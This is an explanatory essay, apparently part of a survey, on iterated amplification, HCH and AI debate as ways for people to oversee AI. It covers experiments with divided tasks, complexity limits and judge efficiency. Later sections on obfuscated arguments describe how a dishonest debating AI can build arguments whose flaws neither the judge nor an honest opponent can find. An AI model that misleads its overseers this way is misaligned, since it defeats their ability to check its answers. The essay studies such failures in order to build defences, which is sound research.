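Christiano's confidence came mostly from a game in which someone names a task that seems impossible to divide and Christiano suggests a division. To Christiano, it seemed "very hard to get stuck". A task that Christiano could not divide would be evidence against universality, especially if competing systems could do it and no outside source could replace the missing skill. A division whose parts were harder to learn than the whole task would also count against amplification. Dai's example was predicting a property of a molecule. A model might learn to do this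 directly from measurements, while the team would have to simulate quantum mechanics, or first invent it if H did not know it.

Dai also worried that no example could refute the idea. If a large enough team can do science in general, supporters of the idea can always say that the team will eventually invent whatever method it needs. Christiano instead argued that an ordinary learning system solves the task by some mechanism that doesn't depend on scientific research, and that the team should find and use the same mechanism. Sometimes this requires trial and error, because reasoning alone cannot reveal the contents of a random circuit in a black box.

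The ability to divide tasks well may be the most worrying skill to lose. To split a request into helpful sub-questions, H has to understand what the user means, guess what the user would object to and leave the user in control. Dai argued that people do this with knowledge they can't put into words, as they do when they translate. If a team also splits up the work of dividing tasks, it could therefore end up taking every request too literally. Christiano awarded the argument $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 contest for criticism of the approach.

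Larger messages preserve more skills but protect H less. This conflict fits Yudkowsky's general complaint, in the post published by MIRI, that no single way of specifying the details makes the whole scheme work.

Saunders pointed out that workers who may read as much as they like have an easier job than workers limited to a few words. If workers with unlimited reading can't divide a task, the limited workers can't either. If they succeed, someone still has to find out whether each of their steps can be divided into questions small enough for the impoverished overseer.

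## Experiments with divided tasks

Christiano's game of dividing impossible-looking tasks needs no workers, so it can't show how well a division works when somebody carries it out. Researchers began to test this in 2018, first with small neural networks and volunteers and later with language models. Amplification needs people who can find good sub-questions, a way to combine the answers without losing much, a way to keep mistakes from spreading, and a model that can learn from the results. Each study so far has tested only some of these requirements and assumed the rest.

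### Learning without correct answers

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model can improve by imitating its own amplified answers when nobody tells it which answers are right. They chose five tasks with exact solutions and wrote a procedure for each one to take H's place. The procedure could look up single facts about the problem but had to ask X for everything else.

| Task | Example of a question | How the procedure divides it | Calls to the procedure |
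|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where is item *x* after 13 rounds of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Asks for its place after 6 rounds, then after 6 more, and looks up the last round | 7,000 |
| Definitions | What is *x*, given 64 definitions such as *x* = *f*(*y*, *z*)? | Asks for *y* and *z*, then looks up *f* | 6,000 |
| Wildcards | What is the total value of all strings that match 0??1??, where ? is either digit? | Asks for the total with the first ? set to 0 and then to 1, and adds them | 10,000 |
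| Labelled trees | Which label belongs to the tree that contains *x*? | Asks for a point on the way to the label, then asks the same question about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y* in a network of 64 points? | Asks for the first point on the path and the distance from there, and adds 1 | 24,000 |

In the shuffle task, the procedure can find the result of two or three rounds by looking up each one, so X learned those first. X could then help with four to seven rounds, later with eight to 15, and eventually with up to 63. X was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was a little less accurate than X had been on the level below, because it needed several correct replies from X. X still learned the task despite these losses over five levels.

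For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the correct answers. Amplification was at worst modestly slower and used about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, whereas amplification called the hand-written procedure at most 24,000 times and used a model trained to imitate that procedure for the rest.

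The shortest-path procedure is surprising because one of its questions leads back to itself. To find the first point on the path from *x* to *y*, the procedure puts exactly this question to X and gets a suggestion. It gets a second suggestion by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of *x*. If both suggestions are neighbours of *x*, it asks X for distances and keeps the closer one. (The published version measures the distance to the first suggestion, apparently a slip for *y*.)

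In HCH this delegation would never end, so the limit of EXP doesn't cover it. It works in training because X always gives some answer, which starts out random and can improve slightly each round.

Christiano and colleagues tested only the learning, with no people involved, and they had to make sure the training questions included every sub-question the procedure might ask. This is easy for shuffles, where the sub-questions are smaller versions of the original question, but a designer who wants advice on transit systems would have to anticipate which sub-questions H will ask.

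### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers put the chain of workers who pass on notes into practice. They worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a working program. Each player had ten minutes and then handed a shared document and the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

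The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes or about seven turns per problem. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, so the relay was probably much less efficient. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, the players had little practice working this way, and some problems received far more turns than others.

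The notes were a major obstacle. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. Adding players can't fix this, because each of them has to read the same document. The theorem about chains avoids the difficulty by assuming that H has time to read any notes of polynomial length and knows in advance what to do with them.

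Mistakes were another obstacle. The longest relay had 41 players, who made good progress on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. One line of their code contained a bug that was still there when the last player finished. To find it, someone would have had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts ended with an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

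The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For a problem about prime numbers, the job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and required no knowledge of the rest of the problem. Players also began to cross out old ideas and label their notes so that others could tell what to skip, and some spent whole turns tidying up.

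Finding such a job can be the hard part. A simple problem from the website asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. It becomes easy to divide if we ask a more general question: how many ways are there to write *n* if no part is larger than *m*? Either the sum doesn't contain *m*, or we can take one *m* away, so

ways(*n*, *m*) = ways(*n*, *m* − 1) + ways(*n* − *m*, *m*).

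The answer is ways(100, 99), which is 190,569,291. A worker who receives one of these sub-questions doesn't need to know where it came from. But the original problem doesn't mention *m*, so someone has to think of it before delegating any work.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) gave people the easier job of checking a finished argument. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review. The study used no machine learning. Owain Evans, who had helped run the relay, described its goal as learning about the viability of amplification, debate and related approaches.

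The arguments were trees of claims supporting other claims. With no layers of argument (depth 0), evaluations were no better than chance at telling true main claims from false ones, which is unsurprising because the evaluators hadn't read the review the claims were about. With one or two layers, evaluations were better than chance across a range of settings, because people could spot implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

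This is evidence for the debate version of the Factored Cognition Hypothesis but not for the HCH version, because nobody in the experiment had to find the explanation. Also, the method could distinguish only some of the valid arguments from the invalid ones, and Ought warned that the experiment had methodological limitations.

Longer arguments make this kind of checking harder. If people wrongly reject a sound step one time in ten, and reject an argument when they reject any of its steps, they will accept a sound seven-step argument only 48 per cent of the time. If they become more lenient, they will accept more false arguments. An obfuscated argument may also contain a flaw that nobody can locate.

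### Recursive search in SAT and Go

Yang and colleagues, whose theorems compare nested calls with summaries, trained language models to carry out two searches for which the way to divide the work is well known.

The first was SAT, in the form of puzzles written in ordinary language. Each call contains the original puzzle, the values chosen so far and the clauses that remain. For example, suppose the clauses are:

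- A is true or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- A is false or C is false.

The model first sets A to true. The last two clauses then contradict each other, so this call returns "no". Next, it sets A to false, which leaves only the requirement that B is true, so this call returns "yes". The answer to the puzzle is "yes" if either call returns "yes", so the combining step is an OR.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model with three billion parameters on records of this search. The training puzzles had at most 30 clauses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers, with results for larger models that had received only a prompt:

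| Model | 4–19 clauses | 20–30 clauses | 31–50 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with recursive calls | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88 | 65 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 55 | 49 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The small model clearly learned the search, but the comparison doesn't show how much the recursion contributed. The small model had trained on SAT puzzles and the others hadn't, and a model trained on the same searches without recursive calls might also have beaten them. The result for the longest puzzles is also modest, and because it comes from 100 puzzles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 73 per cent.

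The second experiment, on Go, is a fairer test. Yang and colleagues trained three tiny models of the same size on the same searches to decide whether the player to move can force a win on a 4×4 board. One model kept the whole search in its context. Another also used a single context but could erase old reasoning and keep summaries. The third opened a new context for each position and returned only "win" or "lose". The scores give the percentage of searches that a model reproduced completely:

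| Method | Searches like those in training | Longer searches | Largest context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search in one context | 73.4 | 1.0 | 16,356 |
| One context with summaries | 71.0 | 5.6 | 595 |
| Nested calls | 91.8 | 38.5 | 54 |

On searches like those in training, all three models give the right final answer more than 96 per cent of the time. But there are only two possible answers, so a model can be right for bad reasons. When Yang and colleagues also required the search to be a valid proof of the answer, the scores fell to 81.6 per cent for the whole search, 90.6 per cent for summaries and 96.9 per cent for nested calls.

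Nested calls therefore helped even on a board small enough for a program to solve exactly. Even with these calls, the model still failed to reproduce more than 60 per cent of the longer searches.

### Problems longer than those in training

Nested calls might work better simply because short contexts are easier to handle. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated another explanation, that hiding the rest of the work from a model changes what it learns.

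Two copies of the same small network were trained to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of every result. In this example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One network received the full record of the calculation up to that point. The other received only the sub-problem it was working on, such as square(4), and returned the result.

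With enough training data, both were nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind. The difference appeared when the calculations became longer than any in training, where the limit was 595 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers:

| Length compared with the training limit | Sub-problem only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3 | 79.0 |
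| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 times | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The network with the full record soon did little better than guessing, which would be right one time in ten. The other network stayed accurate because a long calculation consists mostly of sub-problems like those it was trained on. Its accuracy fell in the last row, where some sub-problems were longer than any in training.

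Yang and colleagues' explanation is that learning favours the simplest rule that fits the training data. A network that reads the full record can represent the correct recursive rule with little added complexity, which is why it does well on lengths that appeared in training. But the record may also contain a simpler pattern that happens to give the right answer in training.

To test this, they planted such patterns. In one, a result from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. After they broke this connection, the network with the full record copied the planted value 92.7 per cent of the time and got only 7.0 per cent of the answers right, while the network without access to that value got 87.3 per cent right. Across six such patterns, the full-record network scored between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent, and the other between 86.0 and 99.7 per cent.

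These scores show that a visible shortcut can mislead a model, but they do not measure how often this happens outside these experiments. The researchers deliberately put each shortcut where only one network could see it. A shortcut inside the sub-problem could mislead both networks.

In amplification, a copy of X also receives a sub-question without the surrounding work, so it should get the same protection. After distillation, however, X answers the large question without making any calls. Christiano and colleagues point out that X may solve the problem in a completely different way from H. They considered this an advantage because dividing a problem is often inefficient. But it also means the good results for nested calls on long problems may not carry over to the distilled model.

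### Where a divided task loses information

A correct sub-answer in SAT or Go contains everything the caller needs to know. Summaries of parts of a long document may omit something the caller needs, and the final answer can then be wrong even if each worker did its job well.

In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to separate the sources of loss. Their system cuts a text into chunks and gives each to a worker model. A manager model, also called the aggregator, combines the replies. A planner model writes the instructions for both.

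Suppose we want the second-smallest number in a list, and the system cuts the list into two chunks:

- 2, 9, 14
- 4, 7, 11

The second-smallest number overall is 4. If each worker returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 9 and 7, and no manager can recover the 4 from those. The planner solved this problem by asking each worker for its two smallest numbers. The manager then receives 2, 9, 4 and 7 and can find the answer.

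Xu and colleagues measure the loss by comparing scores. Imagine a test with 100 questions and the following made-up results:

| Replies from the workers | Manager | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, within the agreed format | The best possible | 90 |
| Perfect, within the agreed format | The actual one | 72 |
| The actual ones | The actual one | 54 |

*Task fidelity* is the share of the full score that survives the division itself, here 90/100 = 0.9. *Aggregator fidelity* compares the actual manager with the best possible one when both receive perfect replies, which gives 72/90 = 0.8. *Model fidelity* measures the damage from the workers' mistakes, 54/72 = 0.75. Multiplied together, they give the score of the whole system:

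0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54.

Each factor needs a different remedy. Better workers can raise the 0.75, but if task fidelity is 0.5, even perfect workers and a perfect manager will lose half the score. In amplification, model fidelity depends on the sub-calls, aggregator fidelity on the combining step, and task fidelity on H's choice of sub-questions and the size of the replies.

Nobody has a best possible manager, so Xu and colleagues couldn't measure these fidelities directly. They varied the chunk size instead and compared the results with those of a model that read everything at once. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on texts of 128,000 tokens:

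| Task | Whole text at once | Best score with chunks | Best chunk size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.15 | 1.00 | 16,000 or 32,000 |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 16,000 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.63 | 16,000 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.46 | 4,000 |
| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.28 | 8,000 |
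| Name a hidden character in a script | 0.18 | 0.17 | 64,000 |

(The chunk sizes are those that turned out best, which flatters the division a little, and the scores for different tasks use different measures.)

Division helped most when each chunk could be handled alone. This was true of looking up the value for a key, because the two are in the same place, and of finding the smallest numbers in a list, because they must be among the smallest in their own chunks. Division also helped with answering questions and writing summaries, apparently because the confusion caused by a very long text did more harm than losing the connections between chunks.

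To name a hidden character, by contrast, the workers had to infer who was speaking from how the characters interacted over the entire script, and small chunks separated the clues. The score fell from 0.17 with chunks of 64,000 tokens to 0.04 with chunks of 1,000. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens didn't improve the score, probably because the clues were spread throughout the script.

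Where division works, it can make up for a weaker model. On the number task, GPT-4o scored 0.33 when it read the whole list, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 0.55 when it read the list in chunks. Xu and colleagues argue that a weaker model using chunks must eventually do better than a stronger model reading the whole text, if the stronger model's loss grows faster than the length of the text and each chunk adds only a limited loss. Newer models can read longer texts before their accuracy drops, so the length at which division starts to help will have changed.

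They also compared the planner's instructions with simpler ones that told each worker to solve the original problem for its own chunk. The planner did better, which they took as evidence about the aggregator, but the planner had also rewritten the workers' instructions. In the example with the numbers, workers following the simple instructions drop the 4 before the manager sees anything, so by the paper's definitions the loss isn't a failure of the aggregator. The comparison shows the benefit of asking better sub-questions at least as much as the benefit of combining the replies well.

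### A million steps without a mistake

Even a perfect division of a task fails if small mistakes accumulate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested whether voting can prevent this. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

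If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *s* moves without a mistake with probability *p*^*s*. With one mistake in a hundred moves, the chance of completing 1,000 moves correctly is about 1 in 23,000. With one mistake in a thousand, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. To have an even chance of solving it, the model could make only one mistake in about 1.5 million moves.

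The system, called MAKER, gives every move to a separate call and samples several answers. It accepts an answer as soon as that answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right one wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

For *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The table shows what this does to the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

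| Required lead *k* | One mistake in 1,000 answers | One mistake in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 35% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | More than 99.99% | 98.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer chains need few extra votes per move. Voting also works best on single moves, because votes count together only if they match exactly, and two long sequences of moves rarely do. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, the calculation by Meyerson and colleagues implies that the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as it does with one move per call.

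GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle correctly with a required lead of three. The run took more than three million calls.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they weren't entirely. On one move, the right answer needed 18 votes to win. Each peg's disks were listed from bottom to top, and some of the wrong answers resulted from reading a list backwards and taking the bottom disk for the top one. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, additional votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.

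To reduce such shared mistakes, the system discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers often contained confused, circular reasoning. Discarding them made the first two votes on a move less likely to both be wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method for solving the puzzle. Every call received these instructions:

- If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
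- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

With two disks, for example, the smaller disk goes to the second peg, the larger goes to the third, and the smaller follows it. Each call had to apply this rule to the current positions and pass on the new ones. The calls act like a chain of workers passing short notes, none of whom has to plan ahead or understand why the rule works. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one.

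In a smaller experiment, the model also chose how to divide the problem. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results, others voted on the proposals, and the process continued for up to five levels. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. But schoolbooks explain how to split a multiplication, so the model may only have had to recall a method, which is much easier than thinking of *m* in the problem about sums.

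## Exponentially many calls and what training can deliver

MAKER made more than three million calls to solve a puzzle with 20 disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so 100 disks take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ moves, and a computer that made a billion moves per second would need 40 trillion years. The trees in the proofs about HCH can be larger still. The proofs don't require anyone to run these trees, because they count each reply from X as a single step, however long it takes to compute. This only moves the work to X, which has to give the same answer that the whole tree would have given.

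### Why the optimum is out of reach

One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* turned this into an objection to the safety case for amplification, debate and similar schemes. It has three premises:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. An optimal model trained by one of these schemes would solve such problems.
3. The existing arguments for the safety of these schemes are about optimal models.

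If all of this is true, nobody can build the optimal model, and existing arguments don't show that the models we can build are safe.

The second premise depends on which complexity class a scheme reaches. Strong HCH can solve every decidable problem, including problems outside P. Hubinger had only proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE at the time, so the commenter had to assume that PSPACE is larger than P. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, removed the need for this assumption by showing that weak HCH reaches EXP, which is known to be larger than P. The assumption is still necessary for debate, which reaches only PSPACE.

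Another reader objected that an ordinary laptop can solve problems outside P, given small inputs or enough time. The commenter had meant "can in practice".

Shah replied that the models we train will not be literally optimal, but the commenter pointed out that this is compatible with the objection. Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models, but didn't think this was necessarily bad for the schemes. It just means someone has to find guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal, in Hubinger's view.

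Hubinger is right that the objection doesn't show the schemes to be unsafe. A model can also be optimal on a limited range of questions, such as those about the first thousand steps of Rule 110 on a small ring. But H can't tell from a reply whether a question lies outside that range.

Training also gives a weaker incentive than the proofs might suggest. The model's score is an average over randomly chosen questions, so a perfect score requires the right answer to every question that could come up. But if a question comes up once in 10³⁰ attempts, getting it wrong barely lowers the score, and no real training run will include it. The proof for step 2ⁿ of Rule 110 works upwards from step 0 and relies on the answers to a vast number of such questions.

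### What a fixed number of calls buys

The class results apply to trees with no limit on the number of calls. Ought wanted a guarantee for finite trees, roughly that for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation is enough. We can apply Ought's budget rule to see what a finite number of calls can do. Under this rule, H sets a maximum budget for each sub-call and gets back whatever the sub-call doesn't use.

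Suppose H has 40 calls, exactly enough to find cell 4 at step 3 under Rule 110. H's own call uses one, which leaves 13 for each of the three sub-questions. Each person who receives 13 calls uses one and gives 4 to each of three others. Those people each use one and give 1 to each of three people who read the starting row.

If the system stores every answer, most of this budget comes back:

| | Maximum | Used without stored answers | Used with stored answers |
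|---|---|---|---|
| H's own call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 3 at step 2 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Cell 4 at step 2 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Cell 5 at step 2 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 16 |

The later sub-questions are cheap because they mostly depend on cells that someone has already worked out.

With a million calls, a team without stored answers reaches step 12, and a team with stored answers reaches step 999. With ten million calls, they reach steps 14 and 3,161. Without stored answers, each additional step triples the number of calls needed, so adding more human time hardly helps.

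Guarding against mistakes also uses up calls. If H puts every sub-question to three copies and takes a majority vote, a million calls reach only step 6 without stored answers. Stored answers make the vote less useful, because three copies who look up the same wrong entry will all make the same mistake.

Storing answers doesn't make the largest computations feasible, because at step 2¹⁰⁰ there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ distinct questions. For most tasks, H also won't know in advance how many calls a sub-question needs. Nobody can calculate the budget for "How will this transit system affect rents?" the way we just did for a cell. For a version in which workers can keep improving old answers, Ought suggests giving each sub-question a small share of the budget at first and increasing it later.

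### Fitting the tree into one model

Distillation stores answers and may also cover questions nobody has asked yet. But *n* rounds of training can at best match a tree *n* levels deep. The halving strategy for 2¹⁰⁰ steps has 101 levels, so about 101 rounds might be enough. The strategy for EXP goes back only one step per level, so it would need about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

Even 101 rounds are useful only if X can represent what it is supposed to learn. In the shuffling task that Christiano and colleagues used, a table with 64 lines can record where every item ends up after any number of shuffles. X only has to combine this table with itself to find the result of twice as many shuffles.

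Such a table would be too large for Rule 110 on a ring of 100 cells. It would need one line for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible rows to record where each ends up after 2⁹⁹ steps. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is less than one bit for every 10¹⁶ lines. X would therefore have to find a shortcut. For some rules of this general kind, a shortcut that always worked would make PSPACE equal to P.

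Iterated amplification can therefore deliver the tree's answers only when a reasonably small and fast model can also produce them. Such a model could still be far more capable than H. But the complexity class of the ideal tree is a poor predictor of what training will produce, because we can't tell from the class which of its problems such a model can solve.

### How little a debate judge has to read

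A debate follows only one path through the tree, so a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ steps on the ring takes about 100 rounds instead of 2.5 × 10³⁰ calls. But Alice, who defends an answer, has to know the row at the halfway point, so the debaters do the work that the tree did.

Brown-Cohen's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains a version of debate that demands less of the debaters, which he developed with Irving and Georgios Piliouras. This version treats human judgement as an oracle. For example, a researcher might give an AI a plan for reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, which requires a person's judgement. If the search finds 400 studies, checking this step directly takes 400 judgements.

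With a debate, one is enough:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including a prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that Alice allegedly got wrong.
3. The judge checks this step, asking a person at most once. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

An honest Bob can point to any mistake Alice made, and has nothing to point to if she made none. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the plan, even if the dishonest one uses far more. The method also works if Alice has to find the plan first, because Bob can challenge any step in the justification for it.

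Real people may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Alice predicts the probability that a person will say yes, and the two debaters use a joint coin-flipping procedure to choose an answer with that probability. If Bob challenges the prediction, the judge asks several people and compares their answers with it. The number of human judgements still doesn't grow with the length of the plan.

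These results assume that the task breaks down into steps that people can judge, and that Alice has the resources to write them all out. They also assume that both debaters can predict what people would say, since the analysis doesn't count the work of making those predictions.

The judge also has to read parts of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits this takes. Suppose the question is whether an electronic circuit gives 1 or 0 for a certain input. Alice says 0 and writes down the value at every gate. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of this gate and then three values, one for the gate and one for each input. If the circuit has *s* gates, this takes about

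log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

(If Alice's own record ends in a 1, Bob just points to that.) For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

A judge can't do much better. One who reads ℓ bits, choosing each after seeing the last, could end up reading any of at most 2^ℓ − 1 different bits. If every bit of the input can affect the answer, these must include the whole input, so an input of a million bits requires the judge to read at least 20. Letting the judge choose at random and make a mistake up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

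The same trick works for debates that are much harder to judge. After a long debate, Alice writes out the judge's own reasoning about who won, and Bob points to a mistake in it. So a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n* can settle any debate that a polynomial-time judge can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the judge may also use a polynomially long hint, which can depend on the question's length but not its content.

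They conclude that around 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. This is slightly too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for problems that depend on the whole input, and the proof's upper bound rises with the complexity of the judge's reasoning. If that reasoning takes a circuit of 10¹² gates, the bound is still only 43 queries.

Counting bits is different from counting human judgements, though. The judge uses most of the 43 bits only to find where to look, and the final check is something like whether 1 AND 0 is 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the judge's workload changes when the judge has to ask people about their values, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters don't know. Their results also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The 2024 results don't need this assumption, but they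 require Alice to write out every step in a form that people can judge. A method that avoids both requirements would be useful.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose an AI answers a question in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, each equivalent to 1,000 simpler ones. If people can judge the simpler steps, the full record contains a million steps. If the steps must be divided in the same way three more times, the record grows to 10¹⁵ steps. Such a slowdown may be only polynomial, but the full record would still be far too long to write.

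Alice can write out only the part in dispute if Bob can tell where she is wrong. She gives the first 1,000 steps, Bob points to one, Alice expands it into 1,000 more, and so on. After five levels they have written 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵. Brown-Cohen explains that this doesn't work in general, because Bob may know that Alice is wrong but not where.

We can see this with the number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 from earlier. Suppose Alice says it is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is about 12.1 billion. Alice splits the numbers in that interval into 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each one contains no divisor. Together, these claims imply that the number is prime, and 999 of them are true. The claim about the 16th range is false, because that range contains the number's smaller factor, 193,707,721.

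Bob can win only by choosing the 16th range. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the number isn't prime, but his method didn't reveal a factor, and nobody knew one until Frank Nelson Cole found both in 1903. Between those years, an honest Bob could have been certain Alice was wrong but would still have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right range. A computer can now find the factors at once, but the same argument works with a number hundreds of digits long whose factors are too large to find.

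In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They don't think the prime number example would cause trouble in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They are more worried about the debates people held on physics questions involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. For every question they studied, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that the judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

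The dishonest debater can build such an argument as follows:

1. Choose a claim that would support the wrong answer and that an honest debater might plausibly make. If the answer is wrong, the claim should have about a 50 per cent chance of being true.
2. Argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
3. Defend the claim in the same way, with a new claim.

After enough rounds, the dishonest debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it is easy to argue for almost anything.

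The judge could become suspicious of any long argument whose critic can't find the mistake. But then a dishonest critic can defeat a long honest argument by claiming it must contain a mistake somewhere. Honest arguments about the physics questions were also long. Two of them had around 30 steps each when less than half the argument had been written out. The judge also often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

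Checking steps at random helps only if false arguments contain many mistakes. Checking 60 steps finds a mistake about 95 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of the steps are wrong, but only about once in 17,000 attempts if one step in a million is wrong. If there is enough computing power to check every step, the debate is unnecessary, because the AI can write out the whole argument and a model trained to imitate a person can check it.

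Barnes and Christiano therefore expect much less from debate than PSPACE. They think that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with proofs that a checker can verify in polynomial time using random numbers. MA is similar to NP, which debate already reaches with a single statement.

They also consider obfuscated arguments a possible limitation of amplification. An H who asks about the 1,000 ranges has no reason to distrust 1,000 replies of "no divisor here", and would conclude that the number is prime. An optimal X would give the right reply about the 16th range. But a trained X that always answers "no" is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and for larger numbers it would almost never meet a counterexample in training. H has divided the problem and combined the replies correctly, and nobody notices the error. So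 H may be able to divide a question into simple parts even when nobody can check the answer.

Brown-Cohen describes a possible defence. Bob multiplies two large primes, keeps them secret, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy claims that no range contains a divisor, Bob reveals the primes and shows that Alice's claims about such numbers are worthless. This defence works only if Bob can create questions whose answers he knows and Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

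Creating a puzzle with a known answer is easy for some problems and very hard for others. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into what looks like a random number, and working backwards from the number to the text is hard. Bob can choose a text, calculate its number and ask for a text that produces that number. But if the puzzle is to extend a given random text so that the number begins with many zeros, Bob can't prepare an answer without doing the hard work first.

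One reader asked why Alice couldn't reply "I don't know" to Bob's question. The answer was that this would count against Alice only if the two questions were known to be similarly difficult, and nobody had found a useful way to define that. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a different method for debaters limited to polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list among their open problems whether a judge can need only so few queries when the debaters have this limit.

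### Mistakes that every copy shares

All these results rely on a person answering a simple question correctly. Voting can correct random mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes because the question is misleading.

In May 2025 Irving proposed a way to allow for such mistakes without knowing where they are. Suppose people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions. In the debate, Bob may choose any set of questions up to this fraction and change people's answers to them however he likes. Alice wins only if the argument still works.

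If ε is 1 per cent, Alice can't rely on one person's judgement of a single fact, since Bob will reverse it. Alice needs an argument with enough independent support that Bob can't reverse all of it. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that survives mistakes in any ε fraction of the judgements.

The set of questions may be far too large for Bob to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. For each question that comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether it is in the set and then resets Cliff, so the answer can't depend on the rest of the debate. The judge also asks Cliff random questions to check that the set isn't too large. Cliff needs to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving hadn't found a way to build the set gradually during the debate.

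A more basic difficulty is that the meaning of "1 per cent of questions" depends on which questions we count. We might count the questions that people normally receive, but trained debaters will not choose normal questions. They may find the strange ones that people reliably get wrong and ask almost nothing else. People who are right 99 per cent of the time in ordinary life could then be wrong most of the time in the debate. We could instead count the debaters' questions, which we can observe, but we would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

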